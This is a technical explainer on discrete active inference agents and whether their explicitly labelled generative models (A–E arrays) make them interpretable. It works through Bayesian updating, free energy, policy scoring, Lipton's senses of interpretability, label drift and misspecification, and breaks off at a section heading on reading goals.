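# Can active inference agents be inspected directly? The interpretability claims made for explicit generative models

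## What is an explicit generative model, and what does it mean to interpret an agent?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that began in computational neuroscience and is now also used in machine learning and engineering. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, which it uses to infer what caused the signals it receives and to decide what to do next. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the mathematics of the discrete version, in which time moves in steps and there are finitely many possible situations, observations and actions. An engineer who builds such an agent writes its model as labelled tables of numbers, and some researchers argue that people can therefore read the agent's beliefs and goals directly. Whether they are right depends on how the agent computes with those tables and on what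 it means to read them, since the word "interpretable" covers several properties that a system can have separately.

### The model and its parameters

A generative model is a joint probability distribution that assigns a probability to every combination of hidden states, observations and policies. A hidden state is a variable that the agent cannot observe and must infer, and an observation is a signal that it receives. If the agent is near a source of heat, the sensation of warmth is the observation and the temperature of the source is the hidden state. A policy is a sequence of actions.

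Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *pymdp*, the paper that introduced a Python library of that name, write this distribution as a product of small factors. Leaving out the terms for learning, it reads

$$P(o_{1:T}, s_{1:T}, \pi) = P(\pi)\,P(s_1)\prod_{\tau=2}^{T} P(s_\tau \mid s_{\tau-1}, \pi)\prod_{\tau=1}^{T} P(o_\tau \mid s_\tau)$$

where τ counts the time steps from 1 to T, $s_\tau$ and $o_\tau$ are the hidden state and the observation at step τ, π is a policy, and ∏ multiplies the terms for successive steps. Two assumptions sit in this form. Each observation depends only on the hidden state of that moment, and each hidden state depends only on the one before it and on the action the agent took. Models of this kind go by the name of partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs.

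In a discrete agent every factor is an array of numbers, and the field has settled on letters for them.

| Parameter | Distribution | What one entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood | $P(o_\tau \mid s_\tau)$ | the probability of one observation, given one hidden state |
| B, transitions | $P(s_\tau \mid s_{\tau-1}, u)$ | the probability of arriving in one state from another under action $u$ |
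| C, preferences | $C(o)$ | how strongly the agent favours one observation |
| D, initial state | $P(s_1)$ | the probability of one state before any observation |
| E, habits | part of $P(\pi)$ | the agent's standing inclination towards one policy |

C does not appear as a separate term in the product above. The agent uses it only when scoring policies, and some designers define it over hidden states instead of observations. The pymdp library requires A and B but fills in flat distributions for C and D if the user supplies none, and a flat C leaves the agent indifferent between outcomes.

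Most interesting models split the hidden state into several factors and the observations into several channels. Heins and colleagues describe an agent that must infer the time of day (morning, midday or evening) and whether it rained recently from the light (dark, cloudy or sunny) and the humidity (dry or humid). Its A consists of two arrays, one of 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 entries for light and one of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 for humidity. The designer may set these numbers, or the agent may learn them, in the simplest case by keeping a running count of how often each observation occurs with each inferred state.

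The generative model belongs to the agent, while the generative process produces the agent's observations. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) defines the process as a POMDP with states, observations, actions, a transition function, an emission function and a final time step. Nothing on that list corresponds to C (goals) or E (habits), so these exist only in the model. The agent's A and B approximate the emission and transition functions, and learning brings them closer.

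An agent's generative model need not match its environment. The environment only has to accept the agent's actions and return observations that the agent's A array covers. The demonstration code in the pymdp paper contains a small mismatch. In the agent's A array, the third hidden state produces the third observation about 45 per cent of the time and each of the others about 27 per cent, while the simulated environment draws all three with equal probability. The agent's D also puts it in the second state with certainty, though the environment's first step is equally likely to lead to the first or the second. Da Costa and colleagues go further and allow an agent to represent hidden states that have no counterpart in the world.

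### From observations to beliefs

A belief, in this literature, is a probability distribution over some variable, and the word carries no suggestion of opinions in the everyday sense. The agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(o)}$$

P(s) is the prior, which D supplies at the first step. P(o | s) is the likelihood, which comes from A. P(o), the evidence, is the total probability of the observation across all states, and P(s | o) is the posterior belief. In an invented example, an agent infers whether it rained from humidity alone. D gives rain a probability of 0.25, and A gives humid air a probability of 0.9 after rain and 0.1 otherwise. When the agent observes humid air, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.225 for rain and 0.075 for no rain. The evidence is their sum, 0.30, so the posterior belief in rain is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75.

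With long sequences and many variables the sum behind P(o) grows too large to compute. The agent then chooses an approximate belief Q(s) and adjusts it to make a quantity called variational free energy as small as possible:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)\right] = D_{KL}\left(Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\right) - \ln P(o)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is an average weighted by Q, and ln is the natural logarithm. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The surprise of the observation, −ln P(o), measures only how improbable the observation is under the model. F can therefore never fall below the surprise. Since the surprise doesn't depend on Q, changing Q to lower F always brings Q closer to the exact posterior.

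The same quantity splits another way:

$$F = D_{KL}\left(Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)\right) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ln P(o \mid s)\right]$$

The first term is complexity, the distance the belief has moved from the prior, and the average is accuracy, how well the belief accounts for the observation. In the rain example, if the agent stays at its prior of 0.25, complexity is zero and F is 1.75, all of it misfit (negative accuracy). Moving to 0.75 raises complexity to 0.55 but lowers the misfit to 0.65, so F falls to 1.20, which equals −ln 0.30 and is the lowest F any belief can give.

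Agents often cannot reach the true posterior because they restrict Q to a convenient form. A common restriction, the mean-field approximation, treats beliefs about different time steps as independent. If the time steps are dependent in the true posterior, the lowest F the agent can reach is still above the surprise, and its beliefs are somewhat inaccurate. Da Costa and colleagues describe the choice of form as a trade-off between the quality of the inference and the computation it requires.

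A factor graph makes the computation easier to follow by showing the factors of the joint distribution and which variables each one connects. Da Costa and colleagues draw variables as circles and factors as squares. Koudahl, van de Laar and de Vries (2023), in *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part I*, draw variables as the lines between the squares. For two time steps of the rain agent, D connects to the first hidden state, B connects the first state to the second, and a copy of A connects each state to its observation.

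Inference works by passing messages along the graph's connections. A message is a list with one number per state, and it summarizes everything on the side of the graph it comes from. If B keeps the rain state the same with probability 0.8 and flips it with probability 0.2, a belief in rain of 0.75 at the first step gives a message to the second step of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 for rain and 0.35 against. The air is dry at the second step, so the message from A is 0.1 for rain and 0.9 against. Multiplying the two messages entry by entry gives 0.065 and 0.315, and rescaling them to sum to one gives a belief in rain of 0.17.

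A message also travels backwards through B and revises the agent's belief about the first step from 0.75 down to 0.51. By default, pymdp updates only the belief about the current step; to revise earlier beliefs, the user must select a routine that needs more computation. On graphs without loops, this kind of message passing (belief propagation) gives exact posteriors.

### Scoring a policy

Variational free energy scores beliefs in the light of what has already happened. Expected free energy, written G, scores a policy by what the agent predicts would follow from it, and a lower score is better. For one future time step, with preferences over observations,

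$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\left(Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(o)\right)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\left[H(P(o \mid s))\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

The agent obtains Q(s | π), the states it expects under the policy, by passing its present belief through B. It then passes Q(s | π) through A to obtain Q(o | π), the observations it expects. Risk is the gap between the expected observations and the preferred ones. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one outcome is certain. So ambiguity is high when the policy leads to states that give unclear signals. For a longer policy, the agent adds the scores of the steps.

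The other common way of writing G has expected information gain and expected preference in it:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\left[D_{KL}\left(Q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\right)\right]}_{\text{expected information gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\left[\ln C(o)\right]}_{\text{expected preference}}$$

Information gain is the amount by which an observation would shift the agent's belief about the hidden state. Risk equals minus the entropy of the expected observations, minus the expected preference. Adding ambiguity turns the entropy term into minus the mutual information between state and observation, which is the uncertainty about the observation minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the state. As Koudahl and colleagues note, mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the observation would reveal about the state,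 and the two expressions therefore agree. This equality requires exact posteriors. If C ranges over hidden states, G gains an extra term that is never negative, which Da Costa and colleagues assume to be close to zero when they pass from one version to the other.

The three-state agent from the pymdp code has flat preferences and a choice of two actions. The first action leads with equal probability to the first or second state, each of which has its own observation. The second always leads to the third state, which has a blurred signal. The first action has a risk of 0.41 and no ambiguity, while the second has a risk of 0.03 and an ambiguity of 1.07, for a total of 1.10. The same totals can also be split into expected preference and information gain. Expected preference is then equal for both actions, and the first is better because its information gain is 0.69 and the second's is zero.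 The arithmetic therefore supports explaining the agent's choice either as avoiding unclear signals or as seeking information.

An agent that is still learning A and B has two further terms in G, which reward actions likely to teach it something about those arrays. To choose, the agent combines everything it has on each policy:

$$Q(\pi) = \sigma\left(\ln E(\pi) - F_\pi - G(\pi)\right)$$

$F_\pi$ is the variational free energy of the observations so far, assuming the agent follows π. The softmax function σ turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. (A footnote in Da Costa and colleagues prints the habit term with a minus sign, which taken literally would make habitual policies less likely.) For each action, the agent then adds up the probabilities of the policies that prescribe it now, and it takes the action with the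 largest sum. In the three-state case, with no habits and no evidence yet to distinguish the policies, the first action gets a probability of two thirds. Many implementations also multiply G by a precision parameter, γ, which a reader who had only A to E would miss. The default in pymdp is 16, which lowers the second action's probability to about one in 65,000.

### Senses of "interpretable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine-learning papers often called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that they meant different things by it. He argued that anyone who makes this claim should first define it. He divides the possible definitions into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts something useful from a model but may not reveal how it works. He further divides transparency according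 to whether it concerns the whole model, its parts or the way it learns.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, though he thinks human limits leave room for only a few orders of magnitude of disagreement. Size can refer to the whole model or to the calculation needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes while any single case passes through a dozen, so a person could follow each prediction without ever holding the whole tree in mind. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by the share of multiple-choice questions people answered correctly about the output of mathematical formulas.

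Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and step have an intuitive explanation. A decision tree node that stands for "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this requirement, but anonymous or heavily engineered inputs do not. Lipton adds that even an intuitive parameter can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

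Lipton defines algorithmic transparency as a property of the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on new data, but he held that modern deep learning offered no such guarantee. Later authors have used the term more loosely. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to any model whose mathematical path from input to output can be examined. Taken literally, that would include a neural network with published weights, which does not meet Lipton's definition.

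*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A person can easily work through a linear model with three anonymous inputs by hand and predict its output perfectly without knowing what the inputs stand for.

Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, heat maps of the pixels that most affect an image classifier, and lists of similar past cases. Such explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not describe the process that produced the behaviour. Lipton gives the example of a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game and a second model learns to describe the strategy by imitating human players' explanations. The second model's explanations may be plausible but have little to do with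 why the first model chose its moves. Lipton suggests the same may be true of people, since the processes by which they decide and those by which they explain could be distinct.

A model that is readable by design avoids this problem as long as people read the quantities that drive its behaviour. A sentence that puts those quantities into words, such as "It chose the first action because it wanted information", does not have this protection. It is an explanation added afterwards, even when every number behind it can be inspected.

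Having a model's numbers is not the same as understanding them. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a large enough one can be more opaque than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules that are each easy to apply but too numerous to work through in one's head. A model can also be misunderstood when its numbers are easy to read. Lipton describes one that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The association in the data was real, and anybody could have read it off, but it arose because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model for triage would have withheld the treatment that had been keeping those patients alive.

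## What do proponents claim can be read from such an agent?

In the simplest kind of active inference agent, the designer decides what each hidden state stands for, names it, and then fills in A, B, C, D and E to match. The pneumonia model that Lipton described instead took its numbers from hospital records, and nobody had decided beforehand what each association should mean. Several researchers argue that, because the designer chooses the meanings, people can read this kind of agent in a way that they cannot read a trained neural network. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) makes this case most directly.

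### The argument and its limits

Albarracin and colleagues argue that people may know a trained deep network's inputs and outputs but find the calculation between them too complicated to follow. Most networks also don't track uncertainty about their own parameters, they say, so users have no measure of how far to trust a recommendation. They claim that a generative model avoids both problems. Its factors are "explicitly labeled", so a reader can see from the model's structure what each one contributes. Committing to such a model, they write, "dissolves the explainability problem", because people then have direct access to the agent's beliefs and to the way it updates them. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make the same claim for an observer who wants to reconstruct why an agent chose an action.

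The claim holds only "at one level" and only for a reader who is "fluent in the operation of such models", which few people are. In their introduction, Albarracin and colleagues cite patients and clinicians who want to know the reasons for a diagnosis, but few patients can read a transition array. They suggest that a large language model could put the agent's beliefs into ordinary words for other readers, although they count language models among the black boxes.

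According to one paper, work remains on the agent's access to its own states. The paper proposes an architecture of three stacked generative models. The lowest infers the state of the world and selects visible actions. The middle one takes the lowest model's posterior beliefs as its data and controls attention. The top one tracks where attention currently is. The paper borrows the words "transparent" and "opaque" from research on introspection, where they mean nearly the reverse of what they mean in interpretability research. In introspection research, a process is transparent if the system looks through it and cannot perceive the process itself, and opaque if the system can attend to it and report it.

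Albarracin and colleagues propose this architecture but do not build it or test whether people can explain its decisions, and they leave methods for auditing such systems to future research. They support the proposal with a precedent from neuroscience, where researchers have long explained people's choices and neural responses by writing down a generative model and reading off the beliefs it implies. But a neuroscientist's model is a hypothesis about a brain, and it can be readable yet wrong about the person. An artificial agent's program uses the model itself to select actions, so the precedent is weaker than the case it is meant to support.

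All seven authors list the research lab of VERSES, a company that develops active inference software, among their affiliations, and VERSES supported the paper's open-access publication. In their conflict-of-interest statement, they disclose that they contribute to a standards group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and the paper recommends that group's standards for scaling up the approach. These ties matter when counting the argument's supporters, but they don't affect its validity, since anyone can check its steps.

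Six of the seven, for instance, also co-wrote a white paper on the future of AI, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024), whose twenty authors all list VERSES as an affiliation too. The paper describes models that people can query explicitly and whose inferences they can examine "forensically", for example to find and measure bias. It adds that biased data will produce a biased system whatever technology its builders use.

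Friston and colleagues also extend the claim to representations that an agent learns. A representation is disentangled if each of its variables tracks a separate feature of the world, such as what an object is or where it is. They expect active inference to favour such representations, partly because the complexity term in free energy penalises needless detail, and partly because an agent can discover which features vary independently by acting on them. They write that such low-dimensional representations are more explainable and human-interpretable than generic ones, but they offer no measurement of this. The claim also goes beyond explicitly labelled factors, because a learned variable has no label even when it tracks exactly one feature.

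In the white paper, Friston and colleagues also claim that everything that exists can be described as drawing inferences under a generative model, and they cite a result that all canonical neural networks minimise their free energy. Taken at face value, this means a generative model can't be what makes an agent readable, because opaque neural networks have one too. People can read a narrower kind of model, one that somebody has written down as named tables and that the agent's program consults. The argument about explicitly labelled factors makes sense only for models of that kind.

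Some engineers outside this circle find the idea attractive but are more careful about the evidence. Basaran, Maier and Dressler (2026), in *BRAIN*, built an active inference agent that divides radio capacity among three kinds of mobile traffic. More than two years after the 2023 paper, they describe built-in explainability as an intriguing potential of active inference that has "yet to be concretely validated". They contribute a log that records the agent's belief, the score of every available action and the action it took at each step.

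### What the argument needs

Proponents want to conclude that a person can find out from the model why the agent acted as it did and what it would have done in other circumstances. Albarracin and colleagues don't list their premises, but the conclusion needs five.

| Premise | What follows if it is false | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent computes its action from the model. | The numbers describe the agent but don't explain what it did. | What is left to inspect when neural networks do the inference? |
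| People have access to the whole model. | Part of the cause stays out of sight. | What is left to inspect when neural networks do the inference? |
| The labels are right. | A reader follows the arithmetic and misreports what it is about. | Do the labels on states and preferences mean what they say? |
| A person can follow the calculation. | The record is complete and nobody can use it. | Can people still inspect the model when it has very many states? Do explanations drawn from the model tell people the truth? |
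| All of this survives learning and growth. | The claim covers only small agents that people build by hand. | What can be read from a structure the agent learned for itself? |

For a small discrete agent, the premise about computation is true by construction. The probability of each policy depends only on A to E, the precision γ and the observations so far. The model being inspected is therefore the one that selects the actions, unlike in Lipton's example, where one model plays a game and a separate model explains its moves.

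The mathematics, however, does not depend on the labels. A designer could rename "rained" as "state 1" or "Tuesday" and the agent would behave exactly as before. Heins and colleagues recommend splitting the hidden state into factors partly because this makes a model easier to interpret, but they add the condition that a factorisation is "ideally explicitly designed" so that each factor corresponds to an intuitive feature of the environment. They warn that merging what, where and when into one long list of combined states makes the relationships harder to picture and reason about, although the list can represent the same situations.

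Readers need the labels to know what the agent believes or what its goals are, but not to predict its next action, since the arithmetic works for unlabeled states too. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) requires such meaning in its definition of interpretability. A model's intermediate steps must be meaningful to people without further analysis, and people must be able to intervene on them and change the result. Being transparent as a mathematical function is not enough.

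The premise about growth has the least support. Albarracin and colleagues believe the explainability of active inference "might be scaled up" through shared standards for modelling the world. This is a hope about engineering practice, and they give no reason elsewhere in their argument to expect it.

None of the five premises mentions free energy. According to *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), an audit of language models that put such an agent's decisions into words, any Bayesian filter with an explicit posterior would have worked equally well, so active inference is "not load-bearing" for the results. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that any bounded utility function over observations equals the logarithm of some preference distribution plus a constant, so a designer who writes down C has written down a utility function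 in another notation. A conventional planner with a named model and a stated utility would therefore satisfy the same premises. Active inference adds a separate figure for expected information gain, in the same units as preference, so a reader can compare the two.

### One agent, worked through

For example, an agent faces two arms, left and right, with a reward at the end of one. It sees a cue, chooses an arm, then observes the reward or nothing. Its model contains the following numbers.

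- D gives each location of the reward a probability of 0.5.
- A makes the cue point to the correct arm with probability 0.9. It also makes the reward certain if the agent's arm matches the reward's location and impossible if it doesn't.
- B keeps the reward where it is and moves the agent to the arm it chooses. (Strictly, the agent's own position is a second hidden state factor.)
- C gives "reward" a probability of 0.9 and "nothing" 0.1.
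- E is flat, and the precision γ is 1.

The agent sees a left cue. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for a reward on the left and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for one on the right. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives a posterior belief of 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right.

Next the agent predicts what it would observe on each arm. On the left it expects the reward with probability 0.9, and on the right with probability 0.1. Ambiguity is zero for both, because the outcome is certain once the arm and the location are fixed. Expected free energy is therefore just risk:

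$$G(\text{left}) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.9} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0$$

$$G(\text{right}) = 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 0.8\ln 9 \approx 1.76$$

The softmax turns these scores into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.76) ≈ 0.85 for going left. Changing one number at a time gives the other rows of this table.

| Case | Belief that the reward is on the left | G(left) | G(right) | Probability of going left |
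|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cue, as described | 0.9 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| Right cue | 0.1 | 1.76 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Left cue, preferences reversed | 0.9 | 1.76 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Left cue, 60% reliable in the model | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Left cue, 100% reliable in the model | 1.0 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The agent went left because it saw a left cue, and in its model cues are 90 per cent reliable. It therefore expected the reward with probability 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, and its preferences favour the reward by nine to one. The expected information gain is 0.33 for both arms, since the outcome on either one will reveal where the reward was. The whole difference of 1.76 in G between the arms therefore comes from preference. The two ways of splitting G give the same answer here, unlike in the three-state agent from the pymdp code.

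If the agent draws its action at random from these probabilities, it will go right 15% of the time. When it does, an inspector can see that the choice was unlikely, but there is no further reason to find. A designer can make such choices rarer by raising the precision. At pymdp's default of 16, the chance of going right falls below one in a trillion.

A reader can work out, without running the agent, what it would have done if the cue had pointed right. The entries of A for a right cue give a belief of 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right, the two scores swap, and the agent goes right with probability 0.85.

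If its preferences were reversed, with 0.1 on the reward and 0.9 on no reward, the agent would go right with probability 0.85 after a left cue. It would still believe, with probability 0.9, that the reward was on the left, so it would be avoiding the reward. The original agent would behave the same way after a right cue, but the two cases can be distinguished by the belief in the table's second column.

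An engineer can also change an intermediate step directly, as the definition of generative interpretability requires. Overwriting the belief with 0.5 to 0.5 after the cue arrives makes the scores equal, so the agent chooses each arm with the same probability. The labels are correct in this example only because it assumes a world that fits them. The agent also does not learn, so the example does not test the premise about growth.

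The numbers can be misread even in this agent. In the table's last row, the agent is certain of its reward but has a worse score for going left, 0.11, than the agent that is only 90 per cent sure. This is because C is a distribution of outcomes, which an expectation of 90 per cent reward matches exactly and an expectation of 100 per cent doesn't. The agent's choice depends on the difference between the scores for its two actions, which is larger when it is certain (2.20 against 1.76). Someone who took G as a measure of how good a situation is for the agent would wrongly conclude that it preferred a little doubt.

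For this agent the whole calculation reduces to one line. If p is its belief that the reward is on the left and c is the probability that C gives to the reward, then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = \gamma\,(2p-1)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The formula shows that the preferences can't be read from C alone. An agent with milder preferences, 0.75 to 0.25, and a precision of 2 makes the same choices as the agent above, because 2 ln 3 = ln 9.

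A log in the style of Basaran and colleagues would hold all the figures needed for these answers, provided the reader knows which formula produced them. Their printed algorithm subtracts information gain from risk, which matches neither standard form of G. Both quantities include the entropy of the expected observations, so the score counts it twice and gives an extra bonus to actions with unpredictable outcomes. Another formula in the paper adds information gain, which would penalise learning, although the accompanying text describes a reward for it. In the two-arm agent, the extra bonus would be the same for both arms and would cancel out. In a mobile network it might not cancel, and an operator who checked the logged scores against a textbook formula would get different numbers.

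### The same behaviour from a neural policy

A neural policy is a network that maps observations directly to action probabilities. For the two-arm task, it needs only one weight. The network multiplies its input, +1 for a left cue or −1 for a right cue, by 1.76 and passes the result through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It goes left with probability 0.85 after a left cue and 0.15 after a right cue, the same as the agent.

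This network is as open to inspection as the agent and easier to simulate, since it takes one multiplication instead of a page of arithmetic. The explicit model's advantage here is that it has separate parts that correspond to separate questions. The network's weight of 1.76 is the product of the trust in the cue (0.8), the strength of the preference (ln 9) and the precision (1), and nobody can recover these three factors from their product.

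An engineer can find out how the network would respond to the right cue by changing its input. The engineer can't test reversed preferences this way, because the network contains no preference to reverse. Flipping the sign of the weight would produce the behaviour expected from reversed preferences, but an agent that wanted the reward and believed that cues usually point the wrong way would behave the same way.

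The same ambiguity affects the original behaviour. Consider a second explicit agent whose preferences favour "nothing" by nine to one and whose A array makes the cue point to the wrong arm 90 per cent of the time. After a left cue it believes, at 0.9, that the reward is on the right, so it goes left with probability 0.85 to avoid it. On this task its choices have the same probabilities as those of the first agent and the network. If both agents then learn for certain that the reward is on the left, the first goes left with probability 0.9 and the second goes right with probability 0.9. A person who had read the two C arrays could have predicted this, but could not tell from the network's one weight which agent the network resembles.

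Friston and colleagues also complain that users of non-probabilistic systems cannot know how confident those systems are. That is too strong as stated, because the network does output a probability. But its 0.85 is the probability of an action, which combines the system's confidence with the strength of its preferences. The agent's 0.9 confidence about the reward's location doesn't appear anywhere in the network. A larger network trained on many tasks might well represent something like it internally, but a researcher would have to find that representation and show that the network uses it.

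An observer can also infer an agent's beliefs indirectly, from its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments. At the point where the agent switches from one to the other, their expected utilities must be equal, so an observer who knows this point and the agent's utilities can solve for its implicit estimates of the treatments' effects. A theorem by Richens and Everitt generalises this method to agents that keep succeeding when the mechanisms around them change.

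The method also works on the two-arm task, given the same kind of knowledge. Suppose the observer knows that C is 0.9 to 0.1 and that γ is 1. If the agent or the network goes left 85 per cent of the time after a left cue, the one-line formula gives a belief of 0.9. But this takes many observations. After a hundred choices the observed frequency is typically off by three or four percentage points, so the inferred belief could be anywhere from about 0.84 to 0.97. If the observer doesn't know C, the data fit the second agent, which has reversed preferences and distrusts cues, equally well. Someone who inspects the explicit agent directly can read both the belief and the preference after a single cue.

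## Do the labels on states and preferences mean what they say?

After one cue, a reader who opens the two-arm agent finds the number 0.9 beside the words "reward on the left". The designer typed those words, and the arithmetic that produced the number does not check them. In a 1976 paper, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott called names of this kind wishful mnemonics. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his example of a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. Until proven innocent, McDermott wrote, that researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". A review by Ireson-Paine, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes the mistake as naming code after what its programmer would like it to do instead of what it does.

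McDermott also proposed a test, quoted in *Truly Part of You* on the site Read the Sequences. The programmer replaces the suggestive names with meaningless symbols and sees whether the system still looks impressive. McDermott's example is a semantic network, a program that stores facts as links between words. It might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, only IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) is left, which "looks much more dubious".

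The two-arm agent does better on this test. Suppose an engineer renames its hidden state X, its cues K1 and K2 and its outcomes R1 and R2. The arrays still show that K1 accompanies the first value of X nine times in ten, that X determines which arm yields R1, and that the agent favours R1 over R2 by nine to one. A reader could work out from these links that X records which arm leads to the favoured outcome, so "location of the reward" is a fair summary. But the links can't show whether R1 is food, money or a lit diode, because that depends on how the sensors are wired, which is outside the generative model.

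In some models, no everyday name fits a hidden state's links to actions and observations. Wilson and colleagues simulate a T-maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other, where a cue shows which arm has the cheese. Their model has three numbered hidden states for the next step. Going left and going right both lead to state 1, in which cheese and shock are equally likely, while visiting the cue leads to state 2 or state 3, each with its own observation. Many readers would expect separate states for the two arms. Wilson and colleagues work out what the states mean by tracing their links to actions and observations. Naming state 1 "in the left arm" would have misled readers without changing the agent's choices.

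### Labels that outlast their numbers

A label that fits at first can stop fitting as the agent learns. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses the running counts from which such agents usually learn the likelihood matrix A. After each observation, the agent adds its belief in each state to that state's count for the observation. The probabilities in each state's column of A are the column's counts divided by their total.

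A delivery robot might have a hidden state named "quiet street". Its designer gives the state initial counts of 9 for light traffic and 1 for heavy traffic, so it predicts light traffic with probability 0.9. Then a new road opens nearby, and the robot meets heavy traffic on its next 40 visits. Because the robot can identify the street with certainty from its map, each visit adds a full count for heavy traffic, and the counts become 9 and 41. The state now predicts light traffic with probability 9/50 = 0.18, but it is still named "quiet street".

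The learning rule has worked, because the numbers now match the street, but the label is out of date. An inspector who sees that the robot believes with probability 1 that it is in "quiet street" will conclude that it expects little traffic, when it expects a lot. An inspector who also reads the column of A will notice the problem.

How fast a label drifts depends on the size of the starting counts, which a table of probabilities doesn't show. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues mention two settings for a model that an agent has just selected. The counts in each column can be left summing to one, which makes the agent "impressionable", or multiplied by a large number such as 512. The 40 contrary visits would lower the robot's 0.9 to 0.02 with the first setting, but only to 0.83 with the second.

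Certainty about the state also speeds up the drift. Suppose the robot had no map and had to infer the kind of street from the traffic, starting with equal belief in each kind and a "busy street" column of 1 and 9. After seeing heavy traffic, it would have a belief of only 0.1 in "quiet street", so the "quiet street" column would gain 0.1 of a count and the "busy street" column 0.9. The labels would stay accurate, at least at first, because the agent would attribute most of the heavy traffic to "busy street".

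A state can also have a label when the agent has learned little about it. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, built an agent that forages on a six-by-six grid and dies if its hunger, thirst or oxygen crosses a limit. It learns from experience how its noisy body signals relate to its true levels of need. In one version, the agent's preference for food and water strengthens as its need for them grows. This version visited fewer of the possible levels than an agent with fixed preferences, but learned the ones it visited slightly better. Its estimates for the levels it rarely visited stayed close to the vague starting guess, although each of those levels has a name and a column of numbers like the others.

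Preferences can drift too. Torresan and colleagues note that designers generally have to specify the preference distribution in advance, because most active inference agents can't learn what they should do. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) describes an exception, in which agents start with flat preferences and learn them from what they observe. In a task with a frisbee to find and holes to fall into, some agents learned to seek the frisbee and others the holes. The C of such an agent reflects its history rather than a goal someone chose.

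### States that absorb missing causes

A label can be wrong from the start if the model leaves out a relevant cause, which statisticians call misspecification. The rain agent from the first section starts from a prior of 0.25 for rain and expects humid air with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.1 otherwise. Now suppose that a neighbour's sprinkler, which is not in the model, runs on half of the days without rain and makes the air humid with probability 0.9, as rain does.

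On a humid day the agent still believes in rain with probability 0.75, but the correct figure is now 0.375. The error grows if the agent also learns its prior, D, by averaging its own beliefs over many days. The prior for rain rises until the model predicts humid air as often as it occurs, which is on 60 per cent of days. This happens when the prior reaches 0.625, the share of days with either rain (25 per cent) or the sprinkler running (another 37.5 per cent).

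The state named "rained" now represents "it rained or the sprinkler ran". After humid air, the agent's belief in it is 0.94, which is exactly the probability that one or the other happened and more than twice the probability that it rained.

Inspecting the agent won't reveal the mistake. The model already predicts the frequency of humid air perfectly, so no change to its parameters could lower its average surprise on this signal. Adding a second hidden state for the sprinkler wouldn't be enough, because humidity alone can't distinguish rain from the sprinkler. The agent would need another observation that can, such as a reading from a rain gauge the sprinkler doesn't reach.

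Wilson and colleagues accept that an agent's beliefs may be wrong, and write that the model itself matters for active inference, "not the correctness". That is reasonable for explaining how an agent works, but a person who relies on the label "rained" needs the belief to be about rain.

### Reading a goal from C

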